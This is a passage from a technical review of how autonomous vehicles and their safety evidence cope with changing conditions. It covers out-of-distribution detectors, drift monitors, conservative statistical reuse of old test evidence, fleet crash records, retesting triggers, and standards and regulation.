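The simplest detectors use a classifier's own confidence and flag an image if no class gets a high probability. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, object that low confidence only means the classifier can't decide between the classes it knows. An ordinary photograph of a bus and a van may get a low score, while a network trained only on cars and trucks may confidently label a dog as a truck. They tested 14 networks with thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images. On average, the confidence scores missed more than 60% of the unfamiliar ones.

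Other detectors use features, the numbers inside a network that summarise an image. The Mahalanobis distance D measures how far an image's features z lie from the centre μ<sub>c</sub> of the nearest class, relative to the normal spread:

D² = min<sub>c</sub> (z − μ<sub>c</sub>)<sup>T</sup> Σ<sup>−1</sup> (z − μ<sub>c</sub>)

The matrix Σ records how much each feature varies among training images and which features vary together. If the features are unrelated, the formula divides each difference from the nearest centre by that feature's standard deviation, squares the results and adds them. For example, two unrelated features might have standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. Image A differs from the nearest centre by 4 in the first feature and 0 in the second, so D² = (4/2)² = 4. Image B differs by 0 and 2, so D² = (2/0.5)² = 16. If the features follow a bell curve, 95% of training images have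 a D² below 6. A detector with that threshold flags B and accepts A, although A is twice as far from the centre in straight-line distance.

A detector built on a network can flag unfamiliar inputs only if the network has learned a feature that separates them from familiar ones. Li and colleagues trained a network on aircraft, cats and trucks, then tested the detector on dogs. The network's training had not required it to distinguish dogs from cats. The detector scored a random dog as more unusual than a random familiar image only 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

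Reconstruction methods use an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and rebuilds it. If its training images show only sunny roads, it should rebuild a snowy one badly, so a large error counts as a warning. Density models estimate how probable an image is under the training distribution. Improving a density model can make it worse at detecting unfamiliar images. When Li and colleagues deliberately degraded one, its detection improved.

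A system can run an ensemble, which is several networks trained from different random starts, and treat disagreement between them as a warning that conditions have changed. D'Amour and colleagues found that such networks disagree more often on unusual images, so this can work. But networks trained on the same data can make the same mistake. Li and colleagues add that the members of an ensemble become more alike as training data grow, so they may agree even about something none of them has encountered.

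A single score also does not show what is unusual. Hodge and colleagues point out that a car may need to treat a blurred road sign differently from an entirely new one.

### Watching for drift

A detector that scores one image at a time can't show that familiar conditions have become more common. If night rain grows from 1% to 6% of driving, each rainy image still resembles the training data. A fleet operator can find this change by counting hours in each condition, because 10,000 hours of driving would include about 600 hours of night rain instead of 100. These counts can't reveal a new traffic rule, so the operator has to learn of it from the city or from what happens after the rule changes.

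Some monitors follow a stream of errors instead of inputs. In Guo and Su (2026), in *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees*, the errors come from forecasts of where nearby vehicles will go, which a car can check a few seconds later. Their method uses CUSUM, short for cumulative sum. It splits the errors into blocks and measures how much the pattern in block k differs from the pattern in the training data. It then adds up whatever exceeds a normal difference ζ:

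W<sub>k</sub> = max(0, W<sub>k−1</sub> + D<sub>k</sub> − ζ)

Here D<sub>k</sub> is the measured difference, and the alarm sounds when the total W<sub>k</sub> passes a threshold. With ζ = 0.05 and a threshold of 0.30, a single unusual block with a difference of 0.25 adds 0.20 to the total and causes no alarm. A lasting change that raises the difference to 0.12 adds 0.07 per block and triggers the alarm after five blocks. A milder change that raises it to 0.07 takes sixteen blocks. At 50 errors per block and ten errors a second, the alarm takes 25 seconds for the larger change and 80 seconds for the milder one.

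According to *Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), the classic version of CUSUM has the shortest possible worst-case detection delay when engineers know how prediction errors behave before and after a change. Engineers rarely know how the errors will behave afterward. Ordinary traffic also makes errors jump between a low and a high level. Guo and Su put the chance of a switch at 15% per step when cars follow each other on a highway and at 91% in areas crowded with pedestrians. Their method therefore compares pairs of consecutive errors, so that normal switching doesn't count as drift.

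A monitor that regularly updates its baseline for normal conditions may never flag a slow decline, because each week looks much like the one before. Operators can guard against this by also keeping a fixed baseline from the original tests.

### Results on driving and flight data

*Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) compared several monitors in a simulator, where a network trained in sunshine steered a car at 30 mph. The tests included rain, snow, fog and darkness, as well as deliberately faulty networks driving in sunshine, and produced 265 failures. The table shows the share of failures that each monitor detected one, two and three seconds ahead.

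| Monitor | 1 s | 2 s | 3 s | Correct alarms at 3 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of five networks | 100% | 97% | 84% | 71% |
| One network with random parts switched off (dropout) | 98% | 95% | 83% | 34% |
| Autoencoder | 94% | 79% | 64% | 53% |
| Maps of which parts of the image affect steering | 93% | 89% | 82% | 24% |

The ensemble did best, but the reported results probably overstate its performance. The researchers reported each monitor at whichever threshold had worked best, and the tests contained far more failures than normal driving does, which raises the share of alarms that are correct. In extreme weather, the ensemble detected every failure three seconds ahead, but in milder weather its detection rate fell from 100% at one second ahead to 70% at three. *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019), which introduced the autoencoder method, reported that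 it anticipated 77% of failures up to six seconds ahead, with 1% false alarms in normal driving.

A car travelling at 30 mph covers 40 metres in three seconds. If it brakes immediately, it needs 13 metres to stop on a dry road, 23 on a wet one and 92 on ice, according to the braking formula and friction values used earlier. A three-second warning is therefore long enough in rain but much too short on ice.

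Guo and Su shifted vehicle paths in recordings of real traffic by half a metre on average, which raised the forecast error by 148%. When their monitor detected 95% of the altered data, it also flagged 24% of normal data on highways, 31% in mixed city traffic and 39% in dense city traffic. The best earlier method flagged 36%, 43% and 51%. The shifts stand in for the effects of snow or strange behaviour, so the results may not carry over to real snow. Guo and Su report a delay of about 17 time steps, but they give the matching average time between false alarms as 2, without a unit. If that means two time steps, the monitor would raise false alarms constantly.

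Dario and colleagues tested all three kinds of monitor on 2,212 synthetic runway images. The runway detector made an error on 20% of them. Together, the monitors caught 48% of these errors but also rejected 39% of the images the detector had handled correctly. Since they rejected 41% of all images, rejecting the same number at random would have caught about 41% of the errors. The monitor that used the model's internal features was the only one clearly better than chance, catching 20% of the errors while rejecting 11% of the images.

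The OOD detector in that study checked four simple image properties, including brightness and the number of edges. In the thickest simulated fog, it caught 96% of the runway detector's errors, but only by rejecting nearly every image, and the runway detector had been right on 70% of the rejected images. With a moderate frost-like blur, the runway detector's error rate nearly doubled to 39%, yet the OOD detector still rejected 19% of images, the same as without any blur.

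A threshold that works in development may also fail in use, as two recent studies of robots show. In *RESCUE* (2026), a monitor set for a 5% false alarm rate produced 26.5%. The study also tested whether alarms came early enough to prevent a failure. For one robot controller, alarms at random moments came too late in about 73% of preventable failures, and on one set of tasks a monitor's timing was no better than random. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) tested a monitor that keeps learning after deployment. Its false alarm rate stayed at 8% to 9% in most simulations but rose to between 19% and 37% under compound drift, when failures became frequent.

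### Why most alarms about a rare condition can be false

Suppose a dangerous condition makes up 0.1% of driving. A monitor that checks once a minute detects it 95% of the time and raises a false alarm in 5% of other minutes. In 100,000 minutes there are 100 dangerous ones, of which the monitor flags 95. It also flags 5% of the other 99,900, or 4,995. Only one alarm in 54 is real. In general, with exposure e, detection rate d and false-alarm rate f, the share of real alarms is

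e·d / (e·d + (1 − e)·f)

At the 24% false-alarm rate that Guo and Su found on highways, about one alarm in 250 would be real. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1%.

If 3,000 cars each drove ten hours a day and checked their conditions once a minute, a 5% false-alarm rate would produce about 90,000 false alarms daily. Remote staff who spent a minute on each would need 1,500 working hours a day. Engineers can reduce the number of false alarms that need a response by requiring several alarms in a row, but this also delays the response to real ones.

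The share of real alarms also changes with the environment. If the dangerous condition grows to 2% of driving, 28% of alarms are real, even though the monitor is the same. Staff who learned to dismiss alarms over a quiet summer may then keep ignoring them when more of them are real.

### Is reliable OOD detection possible?

In general, a system cannot tell that it has left the conditions it was tested in. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) proves that no method can learn from familiar examples alone to detect all inputs from classes absent from the training data. If a new class can produce the same images as a known one, no detector can separate them. Detection can be unlearnable even without this overlap, and standard fully connected networks can then learn it only if the number of possible inputs is finite. A digital camera can produce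 only finitely many images, but the number is so large that meeting this condition is of little practical help.

Engineers can still build detectors for narrower purposes. Fang and colleagues prove that detection is learnable under extra assumptions, for example when new images clearly differ from familiar ones in both content and style. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) shows that several of the negative results become positive if the amount of training data needed can depend on the distributions involved, though some cases remain impossible. A detector for thick smoke is therefore a more realistic goal than one that detects anything new.

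Another objection is that unfamiliar inputs are often harmless, as most of the foggy runway images were. Li and colleagues argue that a car should usually cope with such inputs rather than flag them, and that the two aims can conflict. When they trained a network to be unsure about unusual images, its accuracy on altered versions of familiar ones fell by more than ten percentage points. Guérin and colleagues conclude that engineers should judge a monitor by how many wrong outputs it catches, which can be measured on any labelled data. This is sensible, but the labelled data must include the conditions that matter.

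The opposite problem, danger in a familiar-looking scene, is harder to solve by examining images. One remedy is to base the monitor's warnings on the risk of the task. Sun (2022), in *Operational Design Domain Monitoring and Augmentation for Autonomous Driving*, uses failure probabilities from earlier validation to improve warnings on the road. In the earlier invented example, a car fails 40 times more often in night rain than in clear weather, so such a monitor could issue a warning in night rain even if every image looked ordinary. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance similarly combine current weather, light and speed with evidence about the model and its data to estimate the probability that the car will detect obstacles correctly. These methods depend on previously measured failure rates, so they help least with new dangers.

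### What can follow an alarm?

An alarm helps only if the vehicle has something safer to do. The mildest response is to slow down. Yu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *SOTIF risk mitigation based on unified ODD monitoring for autonomous vehicles*, calculate a speed limit for rain by finding the speed v at which a car can just stop within its lidar's detection range s:

(v + ρa)² / (2μg) + vρ + ½ρ²a = s

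Here ρ is the response time, a is how fast the car might accelerate during that time, and μ and g are friction and gravity, as in the earlier braking formula. With ρ = 0.5 seconds and a = 2 m/s², a car with a 100-metre range on a dry road (μ = 0.61 in the model) can drive at up to 69 mph. If rain halves the range and lowers μ to 0.45, the limit falls to 40 mph. The model's friction formula never goes below 0.4, so it doesn't cover ice.

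Slowing down becomes dangerous when drivers behind can't see the slow car in time. Suppose a driverless car slows to 30 mph on a wet motorway in fog, and a driver behind it is doing 65. With a reaction time of 1.5 seconds, that driver needs a gap of about 55 metres to brake to the same speed. If the fog limits visibility to 50 metres, they will probably collide. When many cars slow down together, the danger moves to the end of the queue.

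Stopping in a traffic lane is dangerous because the driver behind would need about 150 metres to stop. Pulling off the road avoids this, but the verge may be soft and the nearest car park may be flooded. A car also shouldn't stop on a railway crossing or in rising water. If a whole fleet stops at once, the cars can block ambulances and each other. An aircraft on approach can't stop, but it can climb away and try again. This uses fuel and works less well if every aircraft in the queue has to do it in the same storm.

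Handing over to a human driver takes time. *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (Hecker, Dai and Van Gool, 2018) describes a model trained to predict where a driving network would depart from what a human driver did, so that the car could warn its driver early. Tesla's visibility warnings, by contrast, sometimes came only just before impact. Each car has its own driver, so cars don't queue for help, but the fog that blinds a camera also makes driving harder for the person taking over. A robotaxi may have nobody on board who can drive.

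Remote staff can help when a single car cannot handle a situation, if the mobile network works and the car can wait safely. They are a poor defence against problems that affect a whole city, as the backlog during the San Francisco blackout showed.

A fleet withdrawn because of dangerous weather still has to drive through it to get off the road. If 1,000 cars return to depots that can together take in ten a minute, the last one waits 100 minutes. The operator therefore has to act on a forecast, long before the cars' sensors detect anything, and accept that some withdrawals will be unnecessary. Withdrawal also leaves passengers without transport, which could be dangerous if they are trying to escape a flood or a fire.

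## How much old evidence still counts after the environment changes?

When summer arrives, an operator whose cars got through the winter without a failure can count the whole winter record as if nothing had changed, or start from zero. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues say that current practice often takes one of these extremes, and that neither is satisfactory.

Counting all the old evidence assumes that the failure rate has not changed. In the earlier invented example, that would mean claiming 1.75 failures per million miles when the true figure had risen to 4.30. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, comes close to the opposite extreme of discarding all of it. According to Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, the standard accepts past operation as evidence only for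 an identical system under identical conditions of use. They acknowledge that a small change can ruin reliability, but say this is rare, so the old record usually remains somewhat relevant. For road vehicles, the strict rule would exclude almost all past evidence, because no two months have the same weather and traffic. Assessors would have to rely on a much shorter new test instead of millions of miles of experience.

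### The least favourable belief that fits the facts

Bayesian statistics lets an assessor give old evidence partial weight. The assessor starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible failure rate, and updates it into a posterior as test results come in. But when failures are rare, tests provide little evidence about the failure rate, so the posterior depends heavily on the prior, and nobody can justify every detail of a prior.

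In Conservative Bayesian Inference (CBI), the assessor makes only a few statements that evidence can support. Many priors are compatible with those statements, and the result is the lowest posterior confidence that any of them would produce.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, give an example using the US rate of 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. An assessor is 90% confident that a driverless car is at least 100 times safer than that, and has no view on how the other 10% is spread. The least favourable choice puts all of that 10% just above the human rate, where the car is too dangerous to accept but safe enough to survive a long test. After n miles without a death, confidence that the car is at least as safe as a human driver is

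θ(1 − ε)<sup>n</sup> / [θ(1 − ε)<sup>n</sup> + (1 − θ)(1 − p)<sup>n</sup>]

where θ is the initial confidence (0.9), ε is the design target and p is the human rate. Confidence reaches 95% after 69 million miles, compared with 275 million in Kalra and Paddock's calculation. An assessor who began with only 10% confidence in the target would need 476 million. The saving comes entirely from the initial 90%, so engineers have to earn that figure in some other way, for example by verifying an independent emergency-stop system.

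### From winter to summer

In August 2026, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues applied CBI to a change of season. In their hypothetical example, a car must fail in no more than 1 in 1,000 summer scenarios. The assessor is 80% confident that the car fails in at most 1 in 10,000 winter scenarios, and equally confident that the same limit holds in summer. The assessor is 90% confident that the car fails no more often in summer than in winter, because adverse scenarios make up 14% of winter driving but only 9% of summer driving.

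The paper puts confidence in the summer claim at 0.844 after 200 summer scenarios without a failure. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises it to about 0.899. The paper estimates that about 120 more summer scenarios would have the same effect, so each winter scenario counts for roughly an eighth of a summer one. The gain levels off as winter evidence accumulates.

These figures seem too high for the stated beliefs. The prior in the table below satisfies all of them, but gives a lower result.

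| Winter failure probability | Summer failure probability | Prior belief | Chance of no failures in 1,000 winter and 200 summer scenarios | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 70% | 0.887 | 0.621 |
| 0 | Just over 0.001 | 10% | 0.819 | 0.082 |
| Just over 0.001 | Just over 0.001 | 10% | 0.301 | 0.030 |
| 1 | 0.0001 | 10% | 0 | 0 |

The car meets the summer requirement in the top and bottom rows, so confidence is 0.621 / 0.733, or 0.847. The formula that Salako and colleagues published in 2021 gives the same answer. Without the winter evidence, this prior gives 0.827, so that evidence adds about 0.02, less than half the gain of 0.055 in the paper. The paper omits its proof, so the reason for the difference is unclear.

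The table also shows why confidence peaks at 0.858 after about 2,200 clean winter scenarios and drops to about 0.76 after 10,000. A car that never fails in winter is more likely to produce such a long clean run than one that fails once in 10,000 scenarios, and in this prior the car that never fails in winter fails too often in summer.

Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022), in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, avoid this by starting from a stronger belief, that there is a 90% chance the car is at least as safe in summer as in winter, however safe it is in winter. More failure-free winter evidence then keeps raising confidence, up to a limit. With 200 summer scenarios and the values above, their formula gives a limit of 0.915.

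The stronger belief is reasonable if the car has the same failure rate in each condition all year and the harder conditions are less common in summer. A fall in the total share of adverse scenarios isn't enough to show this. Suppose adverse scenarios are mostly drizzle in winter, with 20 failures per million scenarios, and mostly cloudbursts in summer, with 40 per million. All other scenarios have one failure per million. The overall rate then rises from 3.7 per million in winter to 4.5 in summer, even though adverse scenarios fall from 14% to 9% of the total. The Warwick paper gives no formula for deriving the 90% confidence from those two percentages, so the 90% is a judgement.

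For a move from summer to winter, the same percentages suggest the opposite, so an assessor would have little reason to believe that winter is no worse. An example from Zhao and colleagues shows how much depends on this belief. A car has driven 69 million miles in one city without a death, and its maker wants 95% confidence that it is at least as safe as a human driver in another city.

| Confidence that the new city is no worse | Further miles needed without a death |
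|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | 170 million |

If that confidence is 10% or less, the worst-case result is zero no matter how far the car drives. The 170 million miles are also more than the 69 million needed in the first city, where the assessor started with 90% confidence in the design target. For the new city, the assessor has only the weaker belief that conditions are probably no worse than in the first.

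### Counting only the tests that fit the new mix

*Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2016) gives a method that does not require engineers to judge which environment is safer, so it also works when a system moves from summer to winter. Engineers divide each condition's share of the new environment by its share of the old tests. The largest ratio is the scale factor S. If the N old tests produced no failures, they count as only N / S tests in the new environment.

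In the invented example, night rain grows from 1% to 6% of driving, so S is 6. Ten million miles without a failure then count as 1.7 million, and the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 0.3 to 1.8 per million miles. Importance weighting would not help here because there are no failures to weight, so its estimate is zero in both environments.

Adding tests in a rare condition before it becomes common can prevent most of the loss. Bishop and Povyakalo consider 3,000 tests, only six of which are in a rare condition. If that condition grows from 0.2% to 10.2% of use, S is 51, and the limit rises from about 1 failure per 1,000 uses to about 51 per 1,000. With 300 extra tests in that condition beforehand, the limit would rise only to 2.2 per 1,000. Their paper is about nuclear protection systems, where engineers can simulate thousands of emergencies, but a car maker could similarly add night-rain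 tests on a closed course in August.

The method assumes that the failure rate within each condition stays the same. It must also assume the highest possible failure rate for any condition the tests left out. If wildfire smoke makes up 0.1% of driving and no test included it, the car might fail on every smoky mile, which would add 1,000 failures per million miles.

### Does the test suite resemble the new environment?

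Both approaches need an estimate of the new mix. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues treat the mix as uncertain when they measure representativeness, meaning how closely a suite of test scenarios matches real driving. Their estimate of a condition's share is

(n<sub>0</sub>y + k) / (n<sub>0</sub> + n)

where y is the share the assessor expected, k is how often the condition occurred in n observed scenarios, and n<sub>0</sub> is how many observations the expectation is worth. Suppose an assessor expected 1% night rain and then found it in 5 of 100 scenarios. If the expectation is worth between 5 and 20 observations, the estimate lies between 4.3% and 4.8%. This range covers only the doubt about the expectation. Five cases in 100 are compatible with a true share anywhere from about 2% to 11%.

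The researchers then compare the suite with the estimated mix, using the total variation distance and the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JSD = ½ Σ<sub>c</sub> p<sub>c</sub> ln(p<sub>c</sub>/m<sub>c</sub>) + ½ Σ<sub>c</sub> q<sub>c</sub> ln(q<sub>c</sub>/m<sub>c</sub>)

Here p<sub>c</sub> and q<sub>c</sub> are the two shares of condition c, and m<sub>c</sub> is their average. A condition that grows from 0% to 1% adds more than 100 times as much to this measure as one that grows from 50% to 51%. Both changes add the same amount to the total variation distance.

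In the paper's example, a suite of 1,600 scenarios deliberately includes extra bad weather, darkness and heavy traffic, yet the paper reports a total variation distance of only 0.001 to 0.005. The paper appears to use the suite's own counts as its observations of real driving, which would make a close match inevitable. The distance between the suite and the expected mix is about 0.11 when calculated directly from the paper's probabilities.

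A large total variation distance isn't necessarily a fault, since testers have good reason to include additional difficult scenarios. A small distance doesn't guarantee safety either. If 5% of driving moves from clear weather to daytime rain, the distance is 0.05 and the invented car's failure rate rises from 1.75 to 1.95 per million miles. If the same 5% moves to night rain, the distance is still 0.05, but the rate rises to 3.70. Engineers should therefore look at the individual conditions as well as the total. The comparison also leaves out conditions outside the operational design domain (ODD), such as floods, so a test suite could match perfectly without including them.

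### When the log doesn't show what kind of failure occurred

Old evidence is harder to reuse if the log lacks detail. Salako and Muhammad consider a monitor that can brake needlessly or fail to brake. They find that it makes no difference whether the log distinguishes these two errors as long as it contains no failures, but the distinction can matter greatly after one failure. In one of their examples, a monitor makes about 900 billion correct decisions and then one error. An assessor who knows which kind of error it was needs about 10 trillion further correct decisions to regain 95% confidence. A calculation that ignores the distinction gives a figure roughly a thousandth as large.

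The labelled failure lowers confidence more because the assessor had allowed for the possibility that a good monitor almost never makes that particular error, so seeing one is strong evidence that the monitor isn't good. If the assessor starts with a weaker belief that puts no lower limit on either kind of error, no amount of further success restores confidence. When labels are missing, Salako and Muhammad recommend calculating the result for every possible split between the two kinds of error and using the lowest.

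They also examine the assumption that successive decisions are independent. If the assessor doubts this assumption, confidence eventually falls as a run without failures gets longer, because an unreliable monitor may have had a long stretch of easy conditions. Their basic results apply only between major software updates or changes of environment. A log that records the software version, weather, light and road type for each decision at least lets engineers pick out the old results that match current conditions.

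### What a fleet's crash record can show

Companies more often cite their total number of crashes, which is much simpler evidence. Waymo's safety data run to June 2026 and cover about 271 million miles without a human driver in Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta. Compared with human drivers over the same distance in those areas, the cars had 95% fewer crashes with serious or worse injuries and 82% fewer in which an airbag went off. The 95% reduction implies about 3 crashes with serious or worse injuries, compared with about 58 for human drivers.

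How a robotaxi fleet's crash rate compares with that of human drivers depends on where and when each drives. Suppose human drivers crash twice per million miles by day and six times at night. If they do 20% of their driving at night, their average is 2.8. A fleet that does half its driving at night should instead be compared with a human rate of 4.0. If the fleet crashes 3.0 times per million miles, its rate is higher than the average for human drivers but lower than the rate for people driving at the same hours.

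Waymo's researchers have developed benchmarks that make this adjustment. *Dynamic Benchmarks* (Chen, Scanlon and colleagues, 2024) began with location. Adjusting for time was harder because nobody had good figures for how many miles people drive at each hour. *Do time of day and day of week matter* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues) used a new source of mileage data to fill that gap. Waymo (2026) reports that over 127 million miles, its cars had 359 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had in the same places, on the same days of the week and at the same times of day. About 53% of those avoided crashes would have happened between 8 p.m. and 4 a.m.

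That is good evidence about past driving in those cities, but the published description doesn't mention matching for weather. A comparison that isn't matched for weather could favour Waymo, which suspends service in some storms while people keep driving and crashing. The crash record also leaves out most of the problems described earlier, because an empty car stuck in floodwater or waiting at a dark junction isn't an injury crash.

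The overall rate is of little use for predicting a new season unless it is broken down by condition. All five areas have mild winters, so even 271 million miles include very little driving in snow. An analyst can calculate the human benchmark for a new city before driverless cars arrive, but not how the cars will perform there. Good results in five different places make a good result in a similar sixth more likely. Waymo (2026) points to Atlanta, where its cars had 94% fewer airbag crashes and 86% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark over 5.4 million miles. That distance is far too short to assess serious-injury crashes, because typical human drivers would be expected to have only about 1.2 of them and would have none about 30% of the time by chance.

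Lin and colleagues conclude that even studies adjusted for exposure can't support general claims beyond the conditions they matched. They add that the company with the most complete mileage data also has an interest in the result, so independent replication is important. Waymo could help by publishing separate mileage and crash counts for rain, darkness and roadworks.

### Retraining can fix one condition and weaken another

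If old evidence shows that a car will do badly in the new environment, its developers can retrain it, but the old results then no longer describe the software on the road. Suppose retraining cuts the invented car's failures in night rain from 40 to 10 per million miles but raises those in clear weather from 1 to 2. In the wetter winter mix, the overall rate falls from 4.3 to 3.2, but in the original summer mix, it rises from 1.75 to 2.35. Running a different version in each season would avoid this increase but would divide the evidence between the versions.

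Old evidence counts for more after some changes than after others. If engineers leave the driving software alone and add an independent monitor that can only prevent unsafe actions, the new system should fail only in situations where the old one also failed. Salako and colleagues treat this as strong support for a "no worse" claim, though not proof. The argument is weaker on the road than in a nuclear plant, because a car that stops unnecessarily can cause a crash. Retraining doesn't provide the same support, because adjusting a network's internal numbers can change its response to any image.

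Frequent updates also leave less evidence about each version. Waymo's total mileage grew from just over 220 million miles in March (Quartz, 2026) to about 271 million in June, or roughly 17 million miles a month. If a company with that mileage made a major change every month, each version would drive only about 17,000 miles in a condition that makes up 0.1% of driving. Even if a version had no failures over that distance, the rule of three would show only that its failure rate in that condition is below about 180 per million miles.

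### When to test again

Regression testing repeats old tests on a new version to check that what used to work still does. Engineers need to compare results scenario by scenario because the total score doesn't show which scenarios fail. If the old version fails 50 of 10,000 scenarios and the new one fails 45, the update may have fixed 25 failures and introduced 20 others, and engineers need to examine those 20. Such changes are likely with neural networks because two networks with almost equal scores can disagree about many individual images, as D'Amour and colleagues found.

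Engineers also need to keep some regression scenarios out of training. They need to run these scenarios in a closed-loop simulator because a new version may brake or steer differently from the old one.

Regression testing does not help when only the environment has changed, because an unchanged network would repeat its old results. The operator needs new scenarios, new frequencies or a new scoring standard. The table lists suggested triggers for each kind of retest.

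| Change | Trigger | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| A known condition becomes more common | Its new share divided by its share of the tests passes a set limit | Add tests in that condition and recalculate the failure limit |
| A new condition or combination appears | The driving log contains something the tests lack | Write new scenarios and restrict driving there until the car passes them |
| The right response changes | A city announces a new traffic rule | Score the old tests again under the new rule |
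| The software or sensors change | A release can affect how the car drives | Run regression tests and reassess how much of the old record applies |
| The fleet grows | Requests for help could exceed the largest number tested | Test the remote staff with many cars at once |

Bishop and Povyakalo's scale factor could supply the limit in the top row. At a value of 2, half of the old tests no longer count. The mathematics doesn't require a limit of 2, and a company with a large safety margin could wait longer. If an operator calculates shares over a whole year, winter may be over before the share of night rain passes the limit. Monthly counts react faster, and the operator can use weather records from earlier years to trigger the tests before winter begins.

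A failed fix should also trigger a reassessment, including of confidence in the next fix. Salako and colleagues suggest basing confidence in an improvement on how often similar changes have made things worse. Waymo's cars kept entering closed freeway lanes after its June update for roadworks, and an assessor should take that into account when the company presents its next fix. Zhao and colleagues' example applies equally to a new software version, so losing confidence in an improvement can add many millions of miles to the driving required.

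## What do standards and regulators require when conditions change?

Retesting costs money and can take cars off the road, so a company may delay it unless somebody requires it. Industry standards describe what a careful developer should do when conditions change, but they are usually voluntary. Regulators can refuse a permit, demand data or stop a fleet.

### Four standards for developers

ISO 21448, the SOTIF standard that defines triggering conditions, sorts scenarios by whether developers know about them and whether they are hazardous. Developers must reduce the risk from the known hazardous scenarios, then search for unknown ones until they can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. Before release, they must also plan how they will monitor cars in use. If the cars meet a triggering condition that the analysis missed, or a known condition turns out to be more common than assumed,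 developers must reassess the risk and decide on a remedy. This may be a software fix or a narrower operational design domain (ODD).

ISO 34503 provides a common vocabulary for describing the ODD, but it does not specify what a company should do when conditions depart from that description. The vocabulary does make departures easier to prove. If an ODD gives a maximum rainfall in millimetres per hour, anyone with a rain gauge can check whether a street was inside it. A restrictive description excludes any condition it does not list, while a permissive one includes any condition it does not rule out. Under a permissive description, a car may therefore drive through wildfire smoke because nobody thought to exclude it.

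UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated environment. The developer links claims in the safety case to safety performance indicators, which are measurements with thresholds. Suppose a company claims that its cars will encounter a flooded road no more than once in 10 million miles. If they encounter five in that distance, the claim is almost certainly wrong, because if it were true, five or more would occur by chance only about 0.4% of the time. The company then has to correct the argument or the car, even if nobody was hurt. These indicators are well suited to distribution shift because a company can use them to track its assumptions about exposure as well as its crashes, though they don't cover assumptions that nobody wrote down.

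ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, deals with machine learning in road vehicles. It requires developers to specify what their data must cover, justify that the data represent the conditions of use, and plan measures for the period after release. If field data no longer resemble the training data, developers have to revisit the data, the model and the safety argument.

Binding rules refer to such standards only loosely. European assessors must be competent in the preliminary version of ISO 21448. California requires a safety case that follows "relevant standards and best practices", but its deployment rules don't name them.

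### Who approves the operating conditions?

Under most of these rules, the company proposes the ODD and a public authority decides whether the evidence for it is good enough.

| Rules | Decision on the ODD | Reports during use | Power to restrict or stop cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Nations (not yet in force) | Manufacturer describes it, approval authority assesses the safety case | Critical and significant events | National authorities |
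| European Union | Manufacturer sets it, approval authority checks the safety argument | Critical events at once, driving outside the ODD within a month, summary every year | Approval authority can withdraw approval; member states regulate use on their roads |
| Great Britain | Government authorises specific locations and circumstances | Depends on detailed regulations | Government can vary, suspend or withdraw authorisation |
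| US federal | No approval in advance | Crashes and safety defects | NHTSA can order a recall |
| California | Manufacturer proposes it, DMV approves the permit | Crashes, mileage, immobilised cars and other events | DMV can restrict, suspend or revoke the permit |

A UN forum adopted its first rules for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules are not yet binding. Under the procedure in a United Nations (2026) notice of 30 July, the regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 at the earliest, unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object within six months. A parallel text is meant for countries such as the US, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

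The new rules leave some of the most relevant details for later. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS IWG* lists topics the drafting group wants to take up next. These include a common way of describing the ODD, which is missing from the first versions, and the requirements for in-service monitoring and safety cases, which need amendment or improvement.

**European Union.** *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* covers driverless vehicles in a predefined area, on a fixed route or in a car park. The manufacturer sets the limits of the operational design domain (ODD), but the vehicle must recognise rain, snow, fog, light levels and road markings, and anticipate leaving the ODD. When it reaches a limit, it must stop in the safest possible place. The list of required conditions doesn't include standing water or smoke, although a manufacturer can add them.

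The approval authority spot-checks the safety argument and has the car tested on a track and in real traffic. The manufacturer must show that the car is no more dangerous than a human-driven vehicle, both overall and in each safety-relevant scenario. The scenario requirement gives some protection against changing conditions. Suppose human drivers crash twice per million miles in clear weather and 20 times in night rain, while the car crashes once in clear weather and 40 times in night rain. If 1% of miles are driven in night rain, the car is safer overall, with 1.39 crashes per million miles against 2.18 for human drivers. If 6% are, the car is more dangerous, with 3.34 against 3.08. A car that matched human drivers in both conditions would match them in any mix of the two. But the requirement covers only scenarios on the manufacturer's list, and showing that the car meets it in a rare scenario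 takes many more tests.

The EU also limits how many driverless vehicles a mistaken approval can affect. Under its small-series scheme, companies can register no more than 1,500 vehicles of each type a year. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) begins to lift this limit for automated parking at speeds of up to 30 km/h. Operators of these systems need a process for assessing planned changes to the operational design domain (ODD).

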